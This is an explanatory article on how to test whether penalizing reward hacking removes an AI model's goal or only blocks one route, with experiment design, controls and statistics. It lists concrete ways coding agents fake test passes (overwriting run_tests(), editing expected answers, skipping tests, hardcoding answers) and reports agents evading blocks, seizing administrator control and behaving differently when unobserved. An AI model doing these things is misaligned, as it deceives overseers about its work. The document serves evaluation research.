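# Novel-opportunity tests: telling whether training removed an AI's goal or only blocked a behavior

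## What is a novel-opportunity test meant to find out?

A novel-opportunity test is an experiment on an AI model that developers have trained to stop doing something. The tester gives the model an unfamiliar way to get the same result and records whether the model uses it. The purpose is to find out whether training removed the model's tendency to pursue that result or only taught it to avoid one way of getting there.

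*Steering RL Training* compares methods for stopping AI models from cheating. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems. A function named run_tests() held the test cases, and the model earned its main reward when that function ran without raising an error. The experimenters had left a loophole that let the model replace the real run_tests() by writing its own version into its answer. Before training, the model tried this on 0.09% of problems. It found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it was exploiting it on about 79% of the evaluation problems, sometimes with a test function that returned without checking anything. In other runs, the experimenters subtracted points whenever a perfectly accurate monitor caught the trick, and the resulting models used it about 0% of the time.

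That last figure comes from problems with the same loophole. Suppose a tester moves the penalized model to a workspace where overwriting the function has no effect, but the model can edit the file of expected answers. If the model changes the file to match its faulty program's output, so that the tests again report success, the penalty removed one technique but left the tendency to fake success. If the model writes a correct program, or hands in a failing one and reports the failure, the tendency may be gone. *Steering RL Training* has the first half of this design (a learned misbehavior, a penalty, and a measurement before and after), but it measures cheating only through the original loophole.

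The outcome is what training penalized the model for bringing about, in this case tests that pass without a correct program. A route is one way of bringing it about. Overwriting the function is the penalized route. Editing the answer file is a held-out route, which leads to the same outcome but which the tester kept out of that training and uses only for testing. Carry-over is the extent to which a reduction on penalized routes also appears on held-out ones.

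Ordinary software work gives an agent many ways to pass tests without solving the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of coding agents by the Qwen Team, reports several. An agent can alter the machinery that runs the tests, change the tests and expected outputs themselves, or write code that works only for the sample inputs it can see. A developer who penalizes one of these behaviors has not trained on the others.

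### What a penalty does to a model

All of these tricks are forms of reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing the task the designers intended. Reward hacking is possible because graders measure stand-ins for the real aim, and a model can exploit a gap between the two. Passing tests stand in for working code, as Rogero (2026) puts it in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, and user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. Whether a wrong program that passes its tests counts as a hack depends on how the pass came about. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies the same kind of cheating in a small arithmetic game, warns that ordinary bugs can also produce code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones.

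Developers mostly discourage reward hacking with one of two kinds of training. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the algorithm compared each answer's score with the average of the 16. The experimenters subtracted a penalty from the score of a forged pass equal to the reward for a correct answer, so that forging gained nothing.

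Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out where the lost probability goes. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probabilities. Write π(y) for the probability of the token that the model chose and π(v) for that of any other candidate. When the answer earns a negative reward, the algorithm changes the raw scores behind these probabilities in proportion to

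- −π(y) · (1 − π(y)) for the chosen token, and
- +π(v) · π(y) for every other candidate.

Penalizing one behavior raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. Suppose a model overwrites the test function with probability 0.6, edits the answer file with probability 0.3 and solves the problem honestly with probability 0.1, and treat each course of action as a single token. One penalty for overwriting lowers its score by 0.24 units and raises the score for editing by 0.18 and for honest work by 0.06, so the other cheat gains three times as much as honest work.

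In real training, correct programs also earn reward, which encourages honest work, and a penalty for editing the file would make editing less likely. Zhu and colleagues were studying mathematics, not goals. The alternatives to a wrong answer included the right one, so the redistribution helped. Penalizing wrong answers alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first-try accuracy on a standard set of problems from 63.2% to 75.7%. But two features of the mechanism carry over to the present question. A penalty acts only on answers the model produces, so a route that is missing from the training environment is never penalized. And once the model stops producing the penalized answer, the penalty stops changing the model, so any tendency that remains can persist.

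The other kind of training is fine-tuning on examples, in which developers show the model text they approve of and raise the probability of that exact text. To stop an agent from forging test results, they might collect transcripts in which an agent responds to a failing test by repairing the program. This makes forgery less likely without penalizing it, because raising the probability of the approved continuation leaves less for the alternatives. Some variants also use failures. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes methods that rewrite a wrong solution into a corrected one, or that label failed attempts as failures so that the model can learn the difference. Like the first kind, this training acts on particular texts in particular contexts, and the model's behavior on an unseen route depends on how it generalizes.

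### The nearest unblocked strategy

The worry that a penalty may only move a problem elsewhere is older than coding agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about risks from advanced AI, called it the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. The fullest statement is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Suppose a system ranks plans by some criterion and puts plan X at the top. Its programmers dislike X and add a penalty P that covers it. The system now picks the best plan that escapes P, which may well be X′, a version of X changed just enough to avoid the penalty.

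The entry describes an imagined AI whose programmers gave it the goal of making humans happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it discovers that it could give people heroin, and the programmers subtract 100 units of value from any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI switches to cocaine. The programmers prohibit a list of drugs, then all forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to drug people, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After each patch, the behavior looks fine for a while. In the entry's notation, the AI's preferences U₁ lead to a bad optimum X₁, and the programmers add a patch P₁ to get new preferences U₂. When more plans next become available, U₂ leads to a bad optimum X₂ that closely resembles X₁.

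Arbital gives three preconditions for this argument. The system must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search that can find a plan similar to the blocked one for the same reason it found the original. The domain must also be rich, in the sense that nobody can list every chemical or trick that does what heroin does. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because one can check every square and be sure that none is secretly equivalent to the forbidden center. Finally, the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess doesn't meet this condition because its rules define a win.

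A commenter on the entry, addressed there as Paul, accepted the reasoning but doubted its importance. He thought designs of the form "maximize this, except in the following bad ways" were "totally doomed" for many reasons, and he expected sensible researchers to build something else. The disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will be maximizers over a rich space of plans. Language models do not settle it, because nobody writes an explicit list of values into them and then adds penalty terms, so the argument does not apply to them directly. Training might still produce a model that looks for ways to reach an outcome, in which case the argument applies to what the model learned. Or it might produce a model that has learned a general concept of cheating from human text, one good enough that a few punished examples make it avoid the whole category. According to Arbital, a handful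 of labeled examples would probably fall well short of that. Which outcome occurs is an empirical question, and a novel-opportunity test is a way to investigate it in one model at a time.

Recent experience with agents gives this worry some support. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) applies it to current training methods, arguing that agents can take too many possible actions for developers to patch every hack. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, collects cases from 2026. When the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. OpenAI found that models in training had exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI revoked the access, patched the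 holes and continued training, but days later the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

In both cases, though, engineers blocked a route from outside. These cases show that agents look for another route when one is blocked, but not what remains after a penalty has trained a model to avoid a route. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They penalized one exploit in training and saw it vanish while another grew. But the second exploit was available and rewarded throughout that training. Training is itself a search for high-scoring behavior, and it can find the nearest unblocked strategy even if the model has no goal.

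### What counts as a goal

To separate the model from the process that trained it, we need a definition of "goal" that an experiment can test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a suitable one by defining agents as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so reducing the flow of water is not its goal.

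Their worked example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left finds it 30% of the time. Watching the mouse go right, however often, can't show whether it is after the cheese or just turns right. So the experimenter moves the cheese, making the probability that it is on the right 0.1. Going left now finds the cheese 70% of the time, and if the mouse goes left, that shows it was after the cheese.

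A trained model has a goal if it tends to bring about an outcome by whatever route is available, so that its behavior changes when the available routes change. Goal removal means that the model no longer tends to pursue the outcome by any route, while route blocking means that it avoids the penalized route but still pursues the outcome by others. A novel-opportunity test distinguishes the two by offering the model a route that was held out of training.

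Two conditions that Kenton and colleagues attach to their definition are important in practice. The first is awareness. A mouse that does not know the cheese has moved will keep going right, whatever it is after, and a model that never finds the editable answer file will leave it alone, whatever its goals are. The second is that the system itself must adapt, rather than the process that produced it. A thermostat does not respond if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues likewise hold that a learned policy whose parameters no longer change is generally not an agent by their definition, while the training process that produced it is. Language models are hard to classify under this condition because their parameters are fixed after training, but they can read a description of their surroundings,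 or explore a file system, and act on what they find. That seems to be enough for the adaptation a novel-opportunity test looks for, as long as the tester does not train the model further with the new route open. Otherwise the result mixes the model's disposition with whatever the training process discovers.

*Discovering Agents* also contains a procedure for telling what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. The tester cuts the link between the thing and its further effects, lets the system know, and sees whether it still adapts. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, and the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, then position was only a means. With the coding agent, a tester could stop the test report from affecting the agent's score and make that clear to the agent. If the agent then stops forging the report, it was pursuing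 the score, and passing tests was only a means to it. This affects how testers should describe the outcome, because an agent that pursues its score might ignore a new way of faking test results when faking no longer raises the score, but take up a quite different way of raising it.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

A novel-opportunity test is meant to tell whether training removed a goal or only blocked one route to it, but there are at least three other possible explanations for why a behavior stopped. Training may have caused broad suppression, in which the model keeps the goal but avoids a whole class of actions, including routes it was never trained on. The original behavior may have been a narrow habit that never involved a goal. Or the model may still have the goal but act on it only when it believes it is unobserved.

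| Explanation | Penalized route | Held-out route | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal removal | Not taken | Not taken, observed or not | Many dissimilar held-out routes, none of them taken |
| Route blocking | Not taken | Taken | The held-out route alone, if the model knows of it and can use it |
| Broad suppression | Not taken | Not taken if it resembles what training punished; taken if it looks different enough | Held-out routes of a very different kind; harmless actions that resemble the punished one |
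| Narrow habit, no goal | Not taken | Not taken, and not taken before the penalty either | The same held-out route offered to the model as it was before the penalty |
| Goal pursued only when unobserved | Not taken while the model thinks it is observed | Not taken in an obvious test; taken when the model thinks nobody is checking | The same opportunity with and without signs of observation |

If only the first two explanations were possible, testing the model on one held-out route would distinguish them, because they predict opposite behavior on it. With all five possible, taking the new route is good evidence against goal removal, provided checks confirm that the model understood what it was doing. Declining the route is less informative, because four of the five explanations allow it.

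In the coding case, broad suppression could mean that the penalty has taught the agent to avoid anything with "test" in its name. The agent will leave the answer file alone, and a tester might conclude that it no longer wants to fake success. But it may also refuse to add a test that its user has asked for, and may still fake success where no test file is involved, for instance by planting known answers in the program itself. Giving the agent both a harmless task that involves test files and a chance to fake success without them would reveal this. Broad suppression has some value, and a developer might be content with it for some purposes, but it only protects against misbehavior that involves what the agent has learned to avoid.

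The model in the opening example may have learned only a narrow habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that a model can hack its reward by following a simple learned rule, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about what earns reward. How far a learned hack spreads seems to vary between families of models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports fine-tuning models on one set of exploits and then offering them others. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models hacked significantly more on the exploits they had not seen, while models from the Qwen family did so only when explicitly asked to hack. That family includes Qwen3-4B, the model that learned to overwrite run_tests(). If it would not have touched the answer file before the penalty, its leaving the file alone afterward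 is no evidence that the penalty removed anything. The test therefore needs a measurement before the penalty as well as after it.

Højmark and colleagues found evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader can affect its behavior, which bears on goals that appear only without an observer. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and the company's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool. Honesty depended heavily on which documents a copy had read for the late checkpoint, but the difference was small for the early one. A model like the late checkpoint could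 turn down a held-out route because it guesses that this particular exercise rewards honesty. Adding more routes that are just as obviously staged would not reveal this.

Real results will seldom fit just one row of the table. Training may weaken a goal without removing it, or block a route in some contexts but not others, and testers observe a rate rather than a yes or no. The table still helps testers decide what to measure, because they need a separate comparison for each explanation they want to rule out.

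### Does "goal removed" mean anything more than "takes no route"?

A philosophical objection to testing whether a goal was removed is that testers should report which routes a model took, without referring to goals. If a goal is a pattern in how behavior adapts, as Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests, then saying a goal was removed means only that the model takes no route to the outcome in any situation. No finite set of tests can establish that, and even if it were true, adding that the goal was gone would explain nothing more.

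The cause of a behavior matters because it affects what a model does in situations nobody has tested. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known example, a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Running right and seeking the coin looked the same in every training level, so the agent's past successes could not show which of the two it had learned. Someone who knew could have predicted what the agent would do when the coin was elsewhere. The same problem is more worrying when a model might be seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that an honest model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically while a grader is watching, so training against a misbehavior may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward, not its preferences. Two models could then decline the same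 ten held-out routes, but one of them would start cheating again if it learned that the grading had stopped.

The reply seems right to us as readers of the evidence only in part.

A claim about why a model refuses goes beyond the refusals already seen, because it implies predictions about cases not yet tried. A refusal alone does not reveal its cause. People moved the coin to find out what the coin agent had learned, and a held-out route can do the same job only if the rival explanations predict different behavior on it. Ten routes that all involve editing a file while obviously being watched provide little more evidence than one. A different kind of route, offered when the model has reason to think nobody will check, is a much harder test of the claim that the goal is gone. If the model declines that route, the claim gains correspondingly more support.

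## How is the test built and scored?

Testers have to settle most of a novel-opportunity test before training starts. If they pick the held-out routes after watching the trained model, they can unintentionally choose the ones that give the expected answer. Few published studies run the whole procedure. The closest parallel is *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). Cue following means changing the answer to a multiple-choice question because the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". The experimenters trained two small models to ignore one kind of hint, then tested them on five kinds kept out of training. Following a hint is not obviously pursuing a goal, so the results do not settle whether training can remove a goal. But the experiment has a baseline, a training control and a score much like carry-over,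 and some of its results show how each can mislead.

### Before the training

The tester first writes down the outcome, because its wording determines what counts as a route to it. For example, an agent might copy a correct solution that somebody left in the workspace. This counts as a route if the outcome is "credit for a problem the agent did not solve", but not if it is "tests that pass without a correct program", because the copied program is correct. Either wording is defensible, as long as the tester doesn't switch to the other after seeing the results.

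Next, the tester measures how often the untreated model takes each route, including the routes that training will never touch, to confirm that there is a tendency to remove. Comparing later results with this starting level also corrects for some measurement errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of models that learn to fool an AI judge, counts hacking as the rise from the level at the first training step, which excludes mistakes the judge was already making.

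The tester then lists the routes and groups those that rely on the same trick into families. For example, replacing run_tests() with a function that returns at once and replacing it with one that prints a success message belong to one family. If training penalized one and the tester held out the other, a low rate on the second would show only that the model recognizes a trick it was punished for. The tester therefore assigns each family as a whole to either training or testing, preferably at random, since a tester who chooses could hold out mostly easy cases. EleutherAI split its 26 exploit types into 13 for training and 13 for testing.

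"Held-out" can mean new questions or new types of cue, and Gupta and colleagues ask evaluators to state which they mean. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat by following planted hints, then compared ways of training the cheating out. The hints came in four families: a line of grader code, a metadata tag, a claim attributed to an authority, and a system note. They tested the models on 200 new questions, but with hints from the same four families. A low cheating rate in their experiment is therefore evidence that the suppression extended to new questions, but little evidence that it would extend to new types of cue.

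Last, the tester writes down predictions and the rule for scoring them. Gupta and colleagues kept theirs in a file that they only added to, and 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched their predictions. They wrongly expected, for example, that one method would carry over best to the held-out hints on one of their models. Without the file, they could easily have found a reason afterward why the method that did carry over best was the one to expect.

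### Training, and two checks after it

Training then penalizes the model only on the penalized families. Afterward, the tester measures the penalized routes again on fresh problems. If the rate has not fallen, the tester has no reduction to check for on other routes. For example, one of the reinforcement-learning runs by He and colleagues started from a copy of Qwen3-4B that followed planted hints on 71.9% of the questions it could otherwise answer, and ended with a rate of 74.8%.

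If the rate has fallen, the tester freezes the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, because the model could learn a new route from further training with that route open. The tester must also test exactly the model that training produced, which is easy to get wrong. Gupta and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra weights used alongside the original ones. Developers often fold an adapter into the main weights for convenience. The experimenters checked 51 of their saved models and found that folding at reduced numerical precision had changed the results of 48 by more than the tolerance they had set in advance, so they reran the adapter results without folding.

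The evaluators now test the model on the held-out routes for the first time, using the same prompts, settings and number of attempts as for every comparison model.

### What the controls are for

A low rate on a held-out route can have causes other than the penalty carrying over, and each control checks for one of them.

The baseline is the untreated model's behavior on the held-out routes, measured before the training. It shows whether the model had any tendency for the training to remove. If the setup has changed since then, testers should rerun the untreated model alongside the trained one.

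One comparison is **a model given equal training on unrelated data**, because almost any training changes a model's behavior somewhat. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a behavior trained in earlier. He and colleagues further trained the model from the failed Qwen3-4B run on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to planted hints, and its rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. That model had partly broken down, and much of the fall probably reflects its return to answering questions normally. Still, nobody could tell from the 5.2% alone that the drop did not come from training against cheating. The direction of the effect is also unpredictable, since the same unrelated training raised the rate of a repaired GPT-OSS-20B model from 5.9% to 11.1%.

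Gupta and colleagues measured this effect directly. Their simplest method trains a model to give, when the hint is present, the answer it gave without the hint. As a control, they trained on the same answers and the same general instruction data but removed the hints. On Gemma-2-2B-it, the control reduced how often the model followed the trained hint by two thirds as much as the method did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it made the model follow hints more. The control was still partly related to the real training because it used the same questions. Control data closer to the real training rule out more side effects, but data that are too close may produce some of the effect that the tester is trying to measure.

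The control model needs the same training algorithm, number of updates and learning rate as the penalized model, and its training data must neither reward nor punish the outcome. Coding problems with an open loophole would be a bad choice, because the control model could learn to cheat on them, which would make the penalized model look better by comparison.

**Explicitly asking the trained model to use the route** is a control for ability. It shows whether the model can find the route and make it work. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) added an instruction to coding agents' prompts on 1,860 tasks, telling them to look for ways of passing the grader without solving the task as intended. Some agent found a hack on 395 of the tasks, and further trials and checking confirmed that 331 could be hacked. A novel-opportunity test can use the same kind of instruction. If the model uses the route in 60% of attempts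 when asked and in none when not asked, lack of skill does not explain the zero.

A failure when asked is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to use the route or the training may have taught it to refuse such requests. Asking the untreated model too helps, because if it succeeds, at least a model of this kind can use the route. Success when asked is not evidence of a hidden goal, since a user who requests an exploit has given permission for it. The request has to stay out of the main test, because one sentence in the prompt can greatly change what the model does. *Countdown-Code* trained two Qwen models on prompts that described the loophole. The models exploited it nearly every time when the description was present, and almost never after the experimenters removed the description.

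The tester should also record how often the model does the task honestly. He et al. tried gradient ascent, which pushes a model away from its earlier cheating answers. On Qwen3-4B, it cut hint exploitation (choosing the planted answer) to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method they tried on that model. But the model did not go back to choosing the right answer. With a hint present, it answered only 0.7% of questions correctly, compared with 39.5% without one.

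Subtler damage can also look like carry-over. One method that Gupta and colleagues tested left Gemma answering D on 54% of questions without a hint. A model that leans toward D will seem to resist every hint that points to another letter. When the researchers adjusted the untreated model's answers to have a similar lean, most of the method's apparent advantage on held-out hints disappeared.

### Deciding whether the model took the route

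A model's explanation is not enough to tell whether it cheated. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models that got their answers from a loophole while writing out reasoning that looked sound. They labeled a response a hack if it earned the reward with the loophole in place but failed to earn it once the loophole was removed.

Wang and colleagues applied this rule differently depending on where the loophole was. In some of their math problems, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. They replaced it with a wrong answer, so a model that copies fails, while a model that works the problem out should be unaffected. Deleting the answer would be a weak check, because a capable model might then solve the problem unaided, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had not been copying before. In other experiments the loophole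 was in the grader, which accepted any negative number as correct in math and any program containing the word "else" in coding. For these, they rescored the model's original response with a sound grader.

Rescoring is the better check when possible, because it uses the response the tester wants to classify. Changing the prompt produces a new response, which may differ from the old one by chance, so the tester should run the new prompt several times.

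Both checks work for a coding agent with little change. If the agent edited the file of expected answers, the tester restores the original and runs the same program against it. If it marked hard tests to be skipped, the tester removes the marks. If it wrote known answers into the program, the tester runs the program on new inputs. For the coding version of the wrong hint, the tester changes one of the visible expected answers to a wrong value before the agent starts. A correct program will fail that test, and a program that copies the expected answers will pass it.

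These checks show that a pass depended on a flaw in the grading, but not that the model exploited the flaw. EleutherAI compared each exploitable grader with a secure one and found that many apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests missed. The tester therefore also needs evidence of how the model passed, such as a changed file or a test marked as skipped.

Guessing is also a problem in multiple-choice tests, because a model can choose the planted answer without using the hint. To account for this, He and colleagues ask each question twice, with and without the hint. They keep the questions that the model answers correctly without it and count how often adding the hint changes the answer to the planted wrong option. GPT-OSS-20B switched on 26.1% of these questions before any special training and on 70.3% after the training that taught it to cheat. The method of reading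 answers also needs checking. Gupta and colleagues found that on up to a fifth of prompts, the letter they read from a model's first output token disagreed with the answer it went on to write.

A model can also take a route and gain nothing from it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants hacks that a program can check for and compares how often models win with and without them. Reading a planted solution file reliably raised the win rate. Exploiting a logical bug often helped less, in part because models did not always see how to use the bug to win. Failed attempts still matter for a question about goals, because an agent that edits the wrong file while trying to fake a pass still shows what it was trying to do. It makes sense for the main rate to count exploits confirmed by removing the loophole, since these are the hardest to dispute, and to report failed attempts next to it. *EvalSafetyGap*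 (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, recommends much of this for any report on reward hacking. Its list includes the rule for deciding what was an exploit, the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests, and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed.

### Calculating carry-over

With rates in hand, the score is a single line:

carry-over = 1 − (trained model's rate ÷ unrelated-training control's rate)

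Both rates come from the same held-out routes. A score of 1 means the trained model never took them. A score of 0 means it took them as often as the control model did, and a negative score means it took them more often. Testers can apply the same formula to the penalized routes to measure how large a reduction could have carried over to the held-out ones.

In an invented example, the control model cheats in 31% of attempts on the penalized routes and the trained model in 0.5%, a proportional reduction of 1 − 0.5/31, or 0.98. On four held-out families, the control model averages 29% and the trained model 24%, a reduction of 1 − 24/29, or 0.17. The penalty nearly eliminates cheating on the penalized routes but reduces it by about a sixth on the held-out families.

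| Held-out family (all figures invented) | Control model | Trained model | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the file of expected answers | 12% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Marking hard tests to be skipped | 8% | 2% | 0.75 |
| Writing the visible tests' answers into the program | 42% | 40% | 0.05 |
| Returning an object that counts as equal to anything | 54% | 54% | 0.00 |
| Average | 29% | 24% | 0.17 |

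None of the four families has a rate close to the 24% average. The model has almost entirely stopped tampering with test files, but it fakes passes inside its own program about as often as before. The two in-program routes account for 94 of the 96 percentage points in the trained model's total. The separate rates suggest that the penalty broadly suppressed anything that touches a test file but left the pursuit of a fake pass otherwise intact. A developer who saw only the 0.17 might conclude instead that the penalty had weakened the tendency a little everywhere.

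The overall score also depends on the order of calculation. Averaging the four carry-over scores gives 0.45, because the rarely used skip marks count as much as the popular equality trick. Averaging the rates first and then dividing gives 0.17, because the families that the control model uses most carry more weight. Both figures are valid, but the tester has to say which one they are reporting, and the four separate rates are more useful than either.

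The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Suppose the untreated model in the example took the held-out routes 36% of the time. Compared with that model, the trained one shows a reduction of 0.33, about twice the real carry-over, and the difference comes from training itself. The experiment by Gupta and colleagues, which uses the same form of score but with the untreated model in the denominator, suggests that a gap of this size is realistic. On Gemma, the method that has a matching control removed roughly three quarters of the model's tendency to follow the trained hint. If the control removed two thirds as much, which is half of that tendency, the reduction relative to the control is about 0.5 rather than 0.75.

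Published figures rarely allow the proper calculation. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested a defense against reward hacking in areas it was not trained on. After training on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the defense lowered gaming of code tests from 61.3% to 48.2%, a score of 0.21 under the formula. After training on answer padding, it lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, a score of 0.42. The starting rates appear to have been measured without the defense rather than after an equal amount of unrelated training, so these scores may overstate its effect. The areas also differ more than two routes to one outcome would.

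The carry-over ratio is unreliable when the control model seldom takes the route. If the control cheats twice in 100 attempts and the trained model cheats once, a difference of one attempt produces a carry-over of 0.5. If the control never cheats, carry-over is undefined. Testers should therefore report both rates and the difference between them along with the ratio.

### Why the families are the sample

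Suppose the tester in the invented example ran each held-out family 200 times, for a total of 800 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the 24% average (the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value) would be 1.5 percentage points.

But the question is what the model does on routes it has not been trained on, and the tester has looked at four kinds of route. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that makes the consequence plain. Applied here, with n families and K runs of each,

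variance of the average = (variance between families + variance within a family ÷ K) ÷ n

Raising K shrinks only the second term. After a few dozen runs per family, the tester knows each family's rate fairly well, but more runs don't reduce the uncertainty about whether four other families would have given different results. Treating the four family rates as four observations gives a standard error of 13.6 points, nine times the naive figure. Miller found a similar effect in DROP, an ordinary reading test with several questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. If all the runs in a group come out alike, the group counts as one observation however many runs it contains.

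Comparing the models family by family recovers some precision, because the two models tend to take the same routes. In the example, the drops from control to trained model are 12, 6, 2 and 0 points, which average 5 points with a standard error of 2.6. Subtracting the two averages as if they came from different families would give a standard error of nearly 18. But with only four families, the 95% interval for the drop still runs from about −3 to 13 points, so the tester cannot rule out zero carry-over.

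Intervals based on so few groups are rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds the usual formulas unreliable for small clustered samples and favors a Bayesian model that gives each task its own success rate. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used fifteen tasks with five attempts at each. It treats the task as the unit of analysis and describes even the resulting intervals as approximate.

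### How many ignored families are enough?

Now take the most favorable result, in which the trained model ignores every held-out family. Medical statisticians have a standard way to handle a count of zero, because small drug trials often end without a single case of the side effect that everyone feared. Suppose the model would exploit a share π of all families. The chance that n families, drawn independently, all turn out to be ones it ignores is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, solve for it:

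upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With four ignored families, the bound is 53%. A model that would exploit half of all families still has a one-in-sixteen chance of passing such a test. The bound falls to 45% with five ignored families, the number of hint types Gupta and colleagues held out, and to 21% with thirteen, the number EleutherAI held out. A bound of 5% requires 59 families, all of them ignored, but EleutherAI's whole collection has 26. For samples over 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the shortcut of dividing 3 by the sample size.

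That guide also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting that a trial had none. The same caution applies to a family of routes that a model appears to ignore, because if the model takes none of them in 100 runs, the same formula still allows a true rate of up to 3%. The bound also assumes that the model knew about each route and could use it, which the explicit request is meant to check.

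### Real families are not random draws

The 53% depends on drawing the families independently from some larger population, which nobody can do. Miller assumes such a population, "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", to make the statistics possible. This assumption is fairly harmless for questions in a mathematics test, but much harder to justify for ways of cheating.

Testers include the routes they can think of, and these tend to resemble the routes developers have already penalized. A model that learned to avoid the familiar routes would then ignore most of the held-out ones too, and the bound would be too low. If a tester instead deliberately picks the most tempting routes and the model ignores them all, the evidence is stronger than the formula indicates.

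Models do not pick loopholes at random. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* recorded a measure of each loophole's "exposure" before training and used it to predict which loopholes the model would come to exploit, and when. If exploitation is partly predictable, a tester could hold out the families most likely to reveal a remaining goal, but those families would no longer be a random sample. Some exploits are also much more common than others. Of the 3,632 exploit trajectories collected in *Terminal Wrench*, 2,243 involve a single category, hollow implementations. Developers mostly care about the share of opportunities a model exploits rather than the share of families, and a model that ignores nine families in ten could still cheat most of the time if real tasks usually offer the tenth.

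The boundaries between families are also unclear. A tester could split "editing test files" into five families, one per file type, and report five ignored families where there was really one. How similar two routes look is a poor guide to whether they belong to the same family. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the training always placed the hint before the question. When the test also placed the trained kind of hint first, every method removed at least 80% of its effect. When the test placed it after the answer options, which most testers would have called the same route, two of the methods removed only 14% to 28%.

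So the bound is best read as what testers could infer from four ignored families if the sampling were ideal. In the data-engineering study, the experimenters treat their intervals as descriptions of the fifteen tasks they used, and testers of held-out routes can treat their results the same way. These testers can name the families, explain how they chose them, and report the rate for each. They can then base any claim about unseen routes on an argument that those routes work in similar ways.

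## How can testers find a route that is new to the model?

A held-out route must not have appeared in the training that penalized the behavior, but the model may still have read about it. For example, testers can use editing a file of expected answers as a route even if the agent has seen a forum post about it, as long as nobody trained the agent to leave the file alone.

### Four degrees of novelty

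Testers can vary the task in four ways for the coding agent that was punished in training for overwriting run_tests(). The smallest change is new wording, where they rewrite the task and rename the function but leave the loophole in place. They can also give the agent a new tool for the same trick. For example, the agent can no longer define a function in its answer, but it can use a command line to overwrite the file that stores the function. A new mechanism produces the false pass in a different way, such as editing the expected answers. In a new domain, the task may not involve programming at all. For example, an agent doing data entry might invent a missing record because the validation script checks only the format.

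The further a route is from the training, the more the tester learns if the model declines it. But moving to a new domain often changes the outcome as well as the route. For example, data entry involves no program to test, so the tester has to replace "tests that pass without a correct program" with a broader outcome, such as "a high score without the work".

A large test suite can contain few situations that are new to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes a suite of scenarios that tempt a model into extreme misconduct, including blackmail. The model behaved almost perfectly, but Anthropic declined to report full results or treat them as reassuring. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, and the model often said it was being tested.

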